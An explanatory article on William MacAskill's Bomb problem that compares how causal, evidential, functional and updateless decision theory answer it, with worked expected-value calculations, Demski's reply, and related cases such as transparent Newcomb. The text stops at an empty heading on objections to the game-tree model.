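# The Bomb problem: should an improbable case count only at its own stated odds?

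## What is the Bomb problem, and what do the main decision theories say about it?

The Bomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what she wants and believes. The philosopher William MacAskill presented it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) as a counterexample to functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had proposed two years earlier. In the problem, an agent who follows FDT takes a box that she can see contains a live bomb, and burns to death, when she could have paid $100 to avoid it. MacAskill regards this result as close to a refutation of FDT. Defenders of the theory reply that the story makes this situation almost impossible for an agent who follows FDT, and that it should count for almost nothing when she decides how to act.

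### The case

An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb that will go off and burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

Long ago a predictor, now dead, predicted the agent's choice by simulating her. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and kept Left empty if the simulation took Left. The predictor's failure rate (ε) is one in a trillion trillion, or 10<sup>-24</sup>. According to a note beside the boxes, the prediction was "Right", so there is a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, she will never meet anyone again, and nobody will ever again predict what she does.

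Most of the story's details rule out an easy way to avoid the problem. Because the boxes are open and the predictor left a note, the agent cannot tell herself that Left may be empty. The predictor is dead, so nothing she does now can change the predictor's mind or earn a reward. She is also alone, so taking Left cannot show other people that she sticks to her plans or help her in a later encounter with a predictor. Her happy life makes death a real loss. Right must have a price, or an agent would have no reason to want Left even when it is empty, but MacAskill keeps that price trivial compared with burning alive.

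The simulation matters because FDT gives weight to a prediction when the predictor has in some sense run the agent's own way of deciding, and a simulation is the clearest case of that. Since the predictor's failure rate is tiny, an agent who would take Left is nearly certain to find no bomb there.

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter under his essay pointed out that this matters. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, and a real bomb there must mean that the predictor made a mistake. A defender of FDT can then take Right like everyone else. Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrote the case to remove the ambiguity. In his version, Bomb*, the predictor foresaw what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. He also replaced the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours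 to clean up, a sensible change because money is of little use to the last person alive. The theories disagree only if the prediction was about an agent who sees a bomb, as in Bomb*.

### Acts, policies and two sets of odds

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If value is measured in dollars, a ticket with a one-in-four chance of paying $100 has an expected utility of $25. Causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theory all rank options by expected utility. They differ in which options they rank and which probabilities they use.

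An act is what the agent does in her actual situation, such as taking Left now. A policy specifies her response to every observation she might make. In Bomb, she might see that Left holds a bomb or that it is empty, so she has four possible policies: always take Left, always take Right, take Left only if it is empty, or take Left only if it holds a bomb.

Prior odds are the probabilities before the agent looks in the boxes, and updated odds are the probabilities after she has looked. For an agent who would take Left even on seeing a bomb there, the prior odds of finding one are 10<sup>-24</sup>. Once she sees the bomb, the updated odds are 1. Most of the argument about Bomb is about which of these two numbers should be used in the calculation.

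### Four theories and Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for these theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a transparent box A contains $1,000 and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take only B.

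Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and her choice cannot change that. If p is the probability that B is full, taking B alone is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both. The predictor, who could follow the same reasoning, has almost certainly left B empty, and she gets $1,000.

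Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility when the act itself is treated as evidence. Taking B alone is strong evidence that B is full, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is equally strong evidence that B is empty, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. She therefore takes B alone, without supposing that her act puts the money there.

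A follower of FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are adding the same two numbers, it makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving a different answer. So when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines the prediction changing to match. She gets the same figures as in the evidential calculation, $990,000 for taking B alone and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes B alone.

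FDT and EDT disagree when the predictor relies on a mere correlation. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives the example of a predictor who only checks whether the agent once had a professor who takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist can still treat her own choice as evidence about what is in box B. A functional decision theorist takes both boxes because the predictor never consulted her decision procedure.

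A second difference, which matters more for Bomb, is how the theories treat observations. A follower of CDT or EDT updates her probabilities on what she observes and then chooses. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, a follower of FDT instead asks what her procedure should output when given this observation as input. She still counts the possibilities in which she would have observed something else.

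Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior odds, even after new observations. Wei Dai set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), as an algorithm that looks for the best output for each input and never explicitly updates its probabilities. According to LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai later revised the theory so that the agent picks a whole policy at once, because an agent who chose each response separately could fail to coordinate with herself. The revision makes no difference in Newcomb's problem. The agent learns nothing about box B before she chooses, so her prior and updated odds are the same and her policy amounts to a single act, taking box B alone.

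### Their verdicts on Bomb

A causal decision theorist takes Right. The bomb is already in Left and her choice can't remove it, so taking Left would kill her, while taking Right costs $100.

An evidential decision theorist also takes Right. She agrees with FDT on Newcomb's problem because her choice there is evidence about what a closed box contains, but in Bomb she has already looked inside the box, so taking Left gives her no new evidence about its contents.

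A functional decision theorist takes Left. If her procedure outputs "Left" on seeing a bomb, then the simulation did the same, so the predictor almost certainly put no bomb in the box, and she saves $100. Seeing the bomb does not change her answer, because she is evaluating how her procedure responds to seeing it.

An updateless decision theorist chooses Left by comparing policies. If her policy is to take Left even if she sees a bomb, she pays nothing and dies only in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she almost always finds one and pays $100. The first policy has the higher expected utility unless she considers a 10<sup>-24</sup> chance of death worse than losing $100.

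A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asked why a supporter of FDT could not simply take Left unless there is evidence of a bomb. On Schmied's reading, the predictor considers what the agent would do if she saw a bomb, and an agent with this policy would take Right. So the predictor puts a bomb in Left, and the agent pays $100 to take Right, as any causal decision theorist would. She can be nearly sure of finding Left empty only if she would take Left even when she saw a bomb in it.

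### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, as well as on how terrible the outcome is. He argues that any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would give her must choose the act that gives her the most. He reasons that she does not need expected utility theory because she has no uncertainty left.

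Bomb meets both conditions once he stipulates that the agent is certain what each choice would bring about. She knows that there is a bomb in Left. She knows that Left means burning to death and that Right means losing $100. The better-paying act is Right, so an agent who takes Left violates the principle. Followers of CDT and EDT comply with it here. (MacAskill expects some readers to object that nobody is ever entirely certain of an empirical fact, and thinks a version of the principle for near-certainty would serve as well.)

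### Demski's reply

Abram Demski commented on a draft of the essay and later posted his comments beneath it. He was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares had written their paper. He regards FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories and UDT as the more concrete statement of what they have in common. In his view, an agent does well if her policy has the highest expected utility by the prior odds, and taking Left is the right answer by that measure. Demski wrote that one way to think about this is that FDT "rejects" problems "which are improbable according to their own specification".

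The word needs some care, and Demski himself put it in quotation marks. An agent who follows FDT still has an answer in Bomb, which is Left. When she works out which strategy is best, she gives the branch in which she faces a bomb only its stated weight, one part in a trillion trillion. A loss that would decide the choice at full weight then counts for less than $100.

Demski points out that if the story contained only the two boxes and their known contents, followers of CDT and EDT would see the same decision problem as before, while a follower of FDT would see a radically different one. Without a predictor, no prediction would depend on her choice, and she would take Right to avoid the bomb, like everyone else. Her verdict in the original problem therefore depends entirely on the story's explanation of how the bomb got there.

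MacAskill described an agent who is already looking at the bomb, but Demski evaluates her by odds that held before she looked. Demski conceded that this could sound like "an unprincipled rejection" of the problem as stated. His defence is that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite account of how agents come to be in it, which he calls the construction, and that the construction supplies the odds. If he is right, the bomb's tiny weight follows from a general rule about decision problems, which people could have reasons to accept without having heard of Bomb. The other possibility is that the theory's defenders have found a reason to count the case at almost nothing because the theory gives a dreadful answer in it. The difference matters beyond Bomb, since a critic can describe any number of rare and awful situations.

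### The dispute from 2017 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as a rival to both CDT and EDT, arguing mainly that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Academic decision theorists were not persuaded. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) discussed a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. He held that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though nearly everyone who takes only one gets a million. Schwarz, who according to Schmied had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, called FDT's verdict on cases like Bomb "insane".

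MacAskill's essay followed in 2019. He wrote it quickly, at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman, to try to understand why many people around LessWrong took FDT seriously when academic decision theorists did not. He apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper should be. Bomb is the first of its objections to FDT. Others concern whether FDT is well defined, for instance whether there is any fact about when two physical processes run the same algorithm.

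Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument on 29 June 2026 by restating MacAskill's case, adding his own objections, and claiming that no academic decision theorists accept FDT. Replies came within days. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted on 3 July by someone who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, proposed a version of FDT meant to avoid the problems of definition, and accepted death in Bomb as a consequence of following a good policy. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defended FDT's record on problems in which the agent knows how the situation works and nobody rewards or punishes her for the theory she holds. By 8 July, Schmied judged that the debate had reached an impasse. He suggested that FDT's supporters stop claiming to do decision theory, call their subject "commitment theory", and keep all their recommendations, including the one about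 the bomb.

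## How does the stated probability lead to taking the box with the bomb?

An agent who follows FDT chooses Left using a short calculation based on the predictor's failure rate, ε, and the loss D. D is how bad burning to death is for her, measured in dollars to compare with the $100 price of Right. The version below compares policies using the prior odds, as UDT does, and FDT gives the same answer here.

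The prediction is about how an agent would act if she saw a bomb, as in Schmied's Bomb*. The calculation assumes that this prediction is wrong with probability ε, whatever she would do. Some readers doubt that the story can determine this probability, but we take it as given for now.

### The calculation

The agent has four possible policies, and she can discard the two that take Right when Left is empty. Taking an empty Left box is free, while taking Right costs $100. The prediction does not depend on what she would do with an empty box, so she gains nothing by paying to avoid one. She only has to decide what to do when she sees a bomb.

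Suppose she would take Left even then. With probability 1 − ε, the predictor foresees this and leaves Left empty, and she takes it and loses nothing. With probability ε, the predictor wrongly expects her to take Right and puts a bomb in Left. She takes Left anyway and loses D.

Now suppose she would take Right on seeing a bomb. With probability 1 − ε, the predictor foresees this and puts a bomb in Left, so she takes Right and pays $100. With probability ε, the predictor is wrong and leaves Left empty, so she takes Left and pays nothing.

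| Policy | Prediction right (probability 1 − ε) | Prediction wrong (probability ε) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left if bomb | Left is empty; she loses nothing | Left holds a bomb; she loses D | −εD |
| Right if bomb | Left holds a bomb; she pays $100 | Left is empty; she loses nothing | −(1 − ε) × $100 |

MacAskill describes an agent looking at a bomb, which happens in two of these four outcomes. An agent who would take Right almost always sees a bomb, while one who would take Left almost never does.

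"Left if bomb" is the better policy when its expected loss is smaller:

εD < (1 − ε) × $100

Dividing both sides by ε gives the largest D at which she should still take Left:

D < $100 × (1 − ε) / ε

At ε = 10<sup>-24</sup>, the right-hand side is $100 less than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. So she takes Left unless burning to death is at least as bad for her as losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

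The choice depends on how D compares with the price of Right. She takes Left as long as burning to death is less than about 10<sup>24</sup> times as bad as paying. The last person in the universe may not care much about $100, and if losing it is only as bad for her as losing a cent would be for someone who could spend the money, the limit on D falls to 10<sup>22</sup> dollars. If she does not mind losing the money at all, she takes Right, because a policy of taking Left carries a risk and saves her nothing she values.

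In his comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski wrote that an agent who follows FDT has "a trillion trillion to one odds of doing better" than one who follows CDT or EDT. The table supports this, but the right choice also depends on the size of the possible loss. If D were 10<sup>30</sup> dollars, "Left if bomb" would give the agent the same odds of doing better, but its expected loss would be a million dollars, so she should take Right.

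### How good does the predictor have to be?

A realistic D might be the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, "Left if bomb" has an expected loss of about 10<sup>-17</sup> dollars, against almost exactly $100 for "Right if bomb". Even the lives of all eight billion people now alive would come to only about 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, roughly a billionth of the break-even value.

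With so much room to spare, the predictor could be far worse and the agent would still take Left. Solving the inequality for ε instead of D gives the highest failure rate at which she does so:

ε < $100 / (D + $100)

For D = $14.2 million, FDT recommends Left only if the predictor's error rate is below one in 142,001. If the predictor errs once in a million predictions, "Left if bomb" has an expected loss of $14.20 and is still a much better policy than taking Right. At one error in 100,000, its expected loss is $142, so she takes Right. The failure rate in MacAskill's story is about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> times smaller than the one in 142,001 threshold.

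| Failure rate (ε) | She takes Left if D is below |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about 10<sup>26</sup> dollars |
| 1 in a billion | about $100 billion |
| 1 in 142,001 | $14.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $99,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |
| 1 in 2 | $100 |

At a failure rate of 1%, a follower of FDT would take Left only if she thought burning to death was less bad than losing $9,900. If D is $14.2 million, the expected loss is $142,000 for "Left if bomb" and $99 for "Right if bomb". So she takes Right and pays the $100, as a causal decision theorist would. A 99% accurate predictor was enough for her to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but there a wrong prediction would lose her only $1,000.

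The last row is a useful check on the formula. A predictor who is wrong half the time is no more accurate than a coin toss, so the agent's policy doesn't affect what is in the box. She then compares D with $100, and FDT and CDT agree for every value of D. As the predictor improves, FDT recommends Left for larger losses.

### What the dollar figure can and cannot show

Burning slowly is worse than most of the deaths that transport officials have in mind. But even if it is a thousand times worse, which makes D $14.2 billion and the break-even failure rate about one in 142 million, the answer in Bomb is unchanged.

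A more serious difficulty is that the value of a statistical life is a price for small risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) states that it does not place a dollar value on individual lives and that it uses estimates of what people are willing to pay. *Standard RIA Values 2025* (2025), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes a similar approach, based on what individuals would pay to reduce their risk of dying. A figure of $14.2 million means, roughly, that people would each pay $142 to eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of death. It does not imply that a person would agree to die tomorrow for $14.2 million, and there may be no sum that would persuade her.

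If the agent thinks about Bomb before she looks in the boxes, she is considering the kind of trade that the official $14.2 million figure covers, a very small risk of death in exchange for saving $100. Once she sees the bomb, taking the box with it means certain death, and the figure no longer applies. So a defender of FDT can use the figure to work out which choice is better given the prior odds, but not to show that the prior odds are the right ones to use.

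D can be finite even if no amount of money would make up for certain death. D is $100 / p, where p is the chance of burning at which the agent would be indifferent between running that risk and losing $100 for certain. If p is one in a million, for example, D is $100 million. She could still turn down every offer for her certain death, because extra money matters less to her the more she has, and she could not spend any of it. D is finite if there is some risk of burning, however small, that she would rather run than lose $100.

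On this definition, the 10<sup>26</sup> dollars in the calculation are the point at which she would refuse to take a risk of about one in a trillion trillion to save $100, so the figure no longer seems an absurd price for a life.

### If burning to death is infinitely bad

Some people say they would not run such a risk at any odds. For such an agent, D is infinite, and so is εD, however small ε is. "Left if bomb" then has an expected value of minus infinity and "Right if bomb" has an expected value of almost −$100, so she takes Right. She can therefore follow FDT fully and never knowingly take a box with a bomb in it.

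This shows how far to take Demski's word "rejects". If the agent really threw the bomb branch out, nothing in it could affect her choice, not even an infinite loss. In fact she changes her answer when the loss is large enough, and also when the failure rate is high enough. She multiplies the branch by 10<sup>-24</sup> and never deletes it. (Some decision theorists do propose treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, but that is a different rule.)

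Making D infinite avoids the problem but creates others. An agent with an infinite D must refuse anything that even slightly raises her chance of burning to death, whatever finite benefit it brings. She can't light a gas stove to cook a better dinner if eating a cold one is even slightly safer. Worse, if each of her options carries some chance of burning, they all have an expected value of minus infinity, so she has no reason based on expected value to prefer a risk of one in a billion to a risk of one in ten.

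People who talk as if they had such values seldom live by them. *The fallacy of the one-sided bet*, a blog post by a teacher of decision analysis, describes asking students how much money they would accept for a one-in-a-billion chance of immediate death. They commonly answer that no amount would be enough. The teacher then points out that they will cross a street to save $1 on a purchase, despite some chance that a car will hit them. At the Department of Transportation's figure for the value of a statistical life, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth about 1.4 cents. That risk is a million billion times larger than the one in Bomb.

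### The button

One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* thought that much of the hostility to FDT's answer arises because people misjudge small probabilities of terrible outcomes, for reasons unrelated to FDT. As a comparison, the commenter described a button that pays $100 to whoever presses it but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning that person to death. The commenter expected that most people would not press it.

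In this case there is no predictor, and the agent has nothing to observe before she decides. Pressing the button is worth $100 − 10<sup>-24</sup> × D, so she should press it if D is below 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. This is within $100 of the break-even value in Bomb. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists would all press. A person who refuses therefore disagrees with all of them, and if she dislikes FDT's answer in Bomb for the same reason, that dislike is no reason to prefer one of the other theories.

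The commenter gave no survey evidence for the guess about most people, but the students' answers make it believable. Nobody has an intuition for a probability as small as 10<sup>-24</sup>. Someone who had pressed the button once a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds ago, would have had less than a one-in-two-million chance of setting off the fire.

But pressing the button resembles only the choice of a policy before the agent looks. Someone who presses it doesn't know what will happen to her, whereas the agent in Bomb does. A person could happily press the button and still think it mad to take a box with a live bomb in plain view. MacAskill's objection is to taking the box with that knowledge, since he stipulates that the agent is certain what each box will do to her. The comparison weakens one reason for being shocked by FDT's answer, that nobody should accept any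 chance of such a death for $100, but it doesn't weaken MacAskill's.

### Bomb with a $1,000 fine

The same commenter proposed a cleaner test that replaces the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps raises the predictor's failure rate. The commenter did not work through the case, but doing so is easy with the formula.

In this version, Left holds either nothing or a fine of $1,000, and Right still costs $100. The predictor puts the fine in Left if she expects the agent to take Right on seeing it. D is $1,000, so the agent should take Left even on seeing the fine when the predictor's failure rate, ε, is below 100/1,100, or one in 11. At the original failure rate, the agent's expected loss from this policy is 10<sup>-21</sup> dollars. At a failure rate of 1%, it is $10, compared with $99 for the policy of taking Right.

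Suppose 10,000 agents have each policy and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Among those who would take Left whatever they see, about 9,900 find Left empty and pay nothing. The other 100 find the fine there and pay $1,000 each, for a total of $100,000. Among those who would take Right on seeing a fine in Left, about 9,900 see one and pay $100 each, for a total of $990,000. The other 100 pay nothing.

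The theories still disagree. A causal or evidential decision theorist who sees the fine takes Right and loses $100, while a follower of FDT takes Left and loses $1,000. The FDT follower violates Guaranteed Payoffs here as she does in Bomb, so anyone who accepts that principle should say she chooses wrongly. But the loss is no longer horrifying, and paying $1,000 in one case out of 100 to avoid paying $100 in the other 99 looks like an ordinary bargain. Many people who recoil from FDT's answer in Bomb might accept it here, or at least find the question hard.

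The fine also shows that FDT's answer doesn't depend on the bad case being practically impossible. If the predictor is wrong 5% of the time, one in 20 of the agents who would take Left sees that Left carries a $1,000 fine. She still takes it, because that policy has an expected loss of $50, compared with $95 for the alternative. MacAskill needed a tiny failure rate only because the loss in his case is death. If his predictor were wrong 5% of the time, followers of FDT would pay the $100 and he would have no counterexample.

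## When do the earlier odds and the updated odds recommend different acts?

In most decisions, the prior odds and the updated odds recommend the same acts. An agent who plans in advance the best response to each possible observation will act just as she would if she waited, updated on what she saw and then chose. The two methods can lead to different acts only if her response to an observation affects something besides what happens after that observation. In Bomb, her response affects how likely she is to see a bomb.

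### Splitting a policy's value into branches

To find the value of a policy, take each observation the agent might make, multiply its probability by the expected utility of what the policy has her do next, and add up the results. In symbols, with π for the policy, o for an observation and u for utility:

V(π) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | π) × E[u | π, o]

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this kind of sum to work out when an updateless agent behaves as if she had updated. She does so if two conditions hold:

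- (a) The probability of each observation does not depend on her policy.
- (b) The payoff after one observation does not depend on how she would respond to another.

Under these conditions the sum becomes:

V(π) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o) × E[u | o, π(o)]

Here π(o) is the act that the policy prescribes after o. Each term now contains only one response, and changing that response leaves all the other terms as they were. The agent can therefore find the best policy by making each term as large as possible. Within a term, P(o) is a fixed number that multiplies the value of every available act equally, so it cannot change which act is best. The best response to o is the act with the highest expected utility given o, which is also what she would choose by updating. (Observations with probability zero are an exception, because no response to them adds anything to the sum.)

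Economists call this agreement dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff define it as the requirement that an agent's updated preferences respect the choices she planned in advance, and they call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. A second property, consequentialism, means here that her preferences after an observation don't depend on what would have happened if she had observed something else. Galanis (2019) points out in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that ordinary expected utility theory is compatible with both, but in Bomb an agent has to give one of them up. If she takes Left as planned, she gives up consequentialism, because she lets the possibility of an empty box influence what she does about a real bomb. If she takes Right, she gives up dynamic consistency, because she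 abandons the plan with the highest expected utility.

### An umbrella and a forecast

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. The forecast predicts rain on 24 of the 30 rainy days and on 7 of the 70 dry days. The agent would pay $2 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $10 to avoid getting wet.

| Policy | Cost over 100 days |
|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella only if the forecast is rain | 31 × $2 + 6 × $10 = $122 |
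| Always carry it | 100 × $2 = $200 |
| Never carry it | 30 × $10 = $300 |
| Carry it only if the forecast is dry | 24 × $10 + 69 × $2 = $378 |

The best policy is to follow the forecast. An agent who makes no plans and updates each morning does the same. After a forecast of rain, the chance of rain is 24 in 31, so leaving the umbrella at home would cost her $7.74 on average, and she pays the $2 to carry it. After a dry forecast, the chance is 6 in 69, so she leaves it at home, which costs her 87 cents on average.

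Both conditions hold because the forecast doesn't depend on what she does with her umbrella, and how wet she gets after a dry forecast doesn't depend on what she would have done after a forecast of rain. How often rain is forecast doesn't matter. If an equally reliable forecast of rain came only once in a million years, the best policy would still be to carry an umbrella that day.

### How Bomb breaks the first condition

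The same method gives these figures for the two policies that matter in Bomb:

| | Left if bomb | Right if bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a bomb | ε | 1 − ε |
| Value after seeing a bomb | −D | −$100 |
| Chance of seeing an empty box | 1 − ε | ε |
| Value after seeing an empty box | 0 | 0 |

Condition (b) holds because an agent who finds Left empty takes it and loses nothing, whatever she would have done about a bomb. Condition (a) fails because the probability of a bomb is ε if her policy is to take Left when she sees one, and 1 − ε if her policy is to take Right, so the two options get different weights. An agent who updates after seeing a bomb leaves out these weights, compares −D with −$100, and takes Right. By the prior odds, she compares −εD with −(1 − ε) × $100, and Left is better.

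A weaker dependence may not be enough to change her answer. If the chance of a bomb is p<sub>L</sub> for an agent who would take Left and p<sub>R</sub> for one who would take Right, then "Left if bomb" is the better policy when:

p<sub>R</sub> / p<sub>L</sub> > D / $100

With D at $14.2 million, the earlier odds and the updated odds recommend different acts only if a bomb is more than 142,000 times as likely for an agent who would take Right as for one who would take Left. In MacAskill's story, it is about 10<sup>24</sup> times as likely.

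Only the ratio matters, so the improbability of the bomb is not by itself a reason to take Left. Suppose there is no predictor, and a lottery puts a bomb in Left with probability 10<sup>-24</sup> whatever the agent would do. The ratio is then 1. "Left if bomb" has an expected loss of 10<sup>-24</sup> × D and "Right if bomb" has an expected loss of 10<sup>-24</sup> × $100, so an agent who follows FDT or UDT pays the $100 if she ever sees a bomb. Demski's remark about FDT "rejecting" improbable problems is therefore a little misleading. The agent avoids the lottery's bomb even though it is just as improbable as the bomb in MacAskill's case would be if she would take Left. She takes Left in MacAskill's case because her response to a bomb determines how probable the bomb is.

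An agent who compares policies in Bomb still takes Right if she has already updated on the bomb. She gives the bomb probability 1 under every policy, so every policy that has her take Left ends in her death. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must choose a decision rule and also stop conditioning on what she has observed.

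### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Condition (a) also fails in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes, so she knows before choosing whether box B holds the million. In the discussion of *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, the LessWrong writer cousin_it (2014) says that in the original formulation, the predictor simulates an agent who sees both boxes full and fills B if that simulated agent takes only B. This setup stops the agent from creating a paradox by doing the opposite of whatever the predictor expected.

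Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent would take only B on seeing it full, she finds it full with probability 0.99. If she would take both, she finds it full with probability 0.01. When B is empty she takes the $1,000 in A under either policy. Her expected payoffs are:

- Only B if full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both if full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

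The prior odds favour taking only B. But once the agent sees a million dollars in B, she can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only B. An agent who updates takes both, and so does anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs, as a commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* noticed.

In Bomb, a follower of FDT almost never has to do the part of her policy that leaves her worse off. Here she does it 99 times in 100, each time leaving $1,000 that she can see and could take. The prior and updated odds can therefore recommend different acts after a very common observation as well as a very rare one. A critic who rejects FDT's answer in Bomb because it gives too little weight to a rare disaster would need a different objection here.

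### Avocado or hummus

MacAskill thought that judging choices by the prior odds gave absurd results even without a predictor. He imagined choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he preferred avocado, but he had since tasted both and learned that he preferred hummus. He argued that avocado has the higher expected utility by the prior, and that FDT, as he understood it, would also recommend avocado, even though he should obviously eat the hummus.

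Demski replied that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Learning that you like avocado and learning that you like hummus are separate information states, and a policy can give a different response in each. So we should use the prior to evaluate choosing avocado in response to learning that you like hummus.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's prior gives a 70% chance that she prefers avocado to hummus, and that her favourite sandwich is worth $10 to her and the other $6. Always eating avocado is worth 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $6 = $8.80, always eating hummus is worth $7.20, and eating whichever she prefers is worth $10. MacAskill compares only the two policies that ignore the tasting. Once the agent also considers policies that depend on it, the one with the highest expected value on her prior is to eat hummus if she learns that she prefers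 it, and avocado otherwise.

The reply works because the case meets both conditions. What she would eat after the tasting does not affect what she discovers she likes, and her enjoyment of one sandwich does not depend on what she would have done had she preferred the other. Another commenter gave the same explanation more simply, saying that nobody is trying to predict the person eating the sandwich.

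Demski has therefore answered the charge that a follower of UDT ignores what she learns, but this does not justify taking Left. "Left if bomb" and "Right if bomb" both respond to what the agent sees, so the freedom to respond to evidence does not favour either. Left is better by the prior only because an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb is much less likely to see one. MacAskill could give up the sandwich example and still ask why that should matter to someone who has already seen the bomb. Demski himself named Bomb and transparent Newcomb as cases where following the best policy is not equivalent to updating.

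### Bomb as a one-player game

Demski also argued that FDT's answer follows from ordinary decision theory. One of his examples is the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world and the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. Demski held that anyone who describes Bomb this way must either leave out the predictor or state the choice in terms of the prior odds, and that Left is then the better choice. That is true if the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". But a causal decision theorist can choose "Left holds a bomb" and "Left is empty" as the states, and insist that her choice affects neither. The policy "Right if bomb" is then better in the first state and equally good in the second. Savage's framework therefore leads to Demski's answer only if one already accepts that the chance of a bomb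 depends on the policy.

His other example is a game tree with a single player. In cousin_it's model, each play starts at the root and follows branches to a payoff. At some points chance picks the branch with fixed odds, and at others the player chooses. An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart, so her strategy must treat them alike. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility for the whole game.

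A tree for Bomb has three stages:

1. The simulated agent sees a bomb and chooses Left or Right.
2. Chance determines whether the prediction matches that choice (probability 1 − ε) or not (probability ε).
3. The real agent sees a bomb if the prediction was "Right" and an empty box if it was "Left". She then chooses a box, and the game ends with a loss of D for taking the bomb, $100 for taking Right, or nothing for taking an empty Left.

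The simulated agent and a real agent who sees a bomb are in the same information set. Choosing Left or Right for that set gives the same expected loss as the corresponding policy, so Left is the best strategy for the whole game as long as D is below the usual limit.

Game theorists often ask for more than this. Subgame optimality is the requirement that a strategy also be best at each later stage, considered on its own. At the last stage, an agent in front of a bomb loses D by taking Left and only $100 by taking Right. Demski describes UDT as dropping the requirement of subgame optimality and CDT as keeping it. (He uses the term loosely. By the textbook definition a subgame cannot split an information set, and cutting off the last stage of this tree would do so.)

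Dropping the requirement makes no difference in ordinary decisions, including many that violate condition (a). An agent who neglects her roof is more likely to see a leak next month, so the chance of seeing one depends on her policy. But how she would respond to a leak does not affect its probability, so she can first work out the best response and then decide whether to repair the roof. This method is called backward induction. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* explains that it works whenever the decision tree contains only the player's choices and chance events with fixed odds, and the player never forgets anything. It can fail when the tree contains what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", whose behaviour depends on the player's strategy for a situation she may not have reached yet. The predictor in Bomb is one of these.

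The answer depends heavily on putting the simulation and the real agent in one information set. If they had separate sets, the best strategy would have the simulation take Left and the real agent take Right if she saw a bomb. She would never burn, and the expected loss would be ε × $100, or 10<sup>-22</sup> dollars. The shared set rules out this strategy because it requires both to respond alike. AlephNeil's case for treating a predictor as another instance of the player rests on philosophical premises, such as the claim that a person and a functionally identical automaton do not differ in principle. A causal decision theorist need not accept these premises, and may regard the simulation's choice as a separate, past event.

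### Objections to the game-tree model

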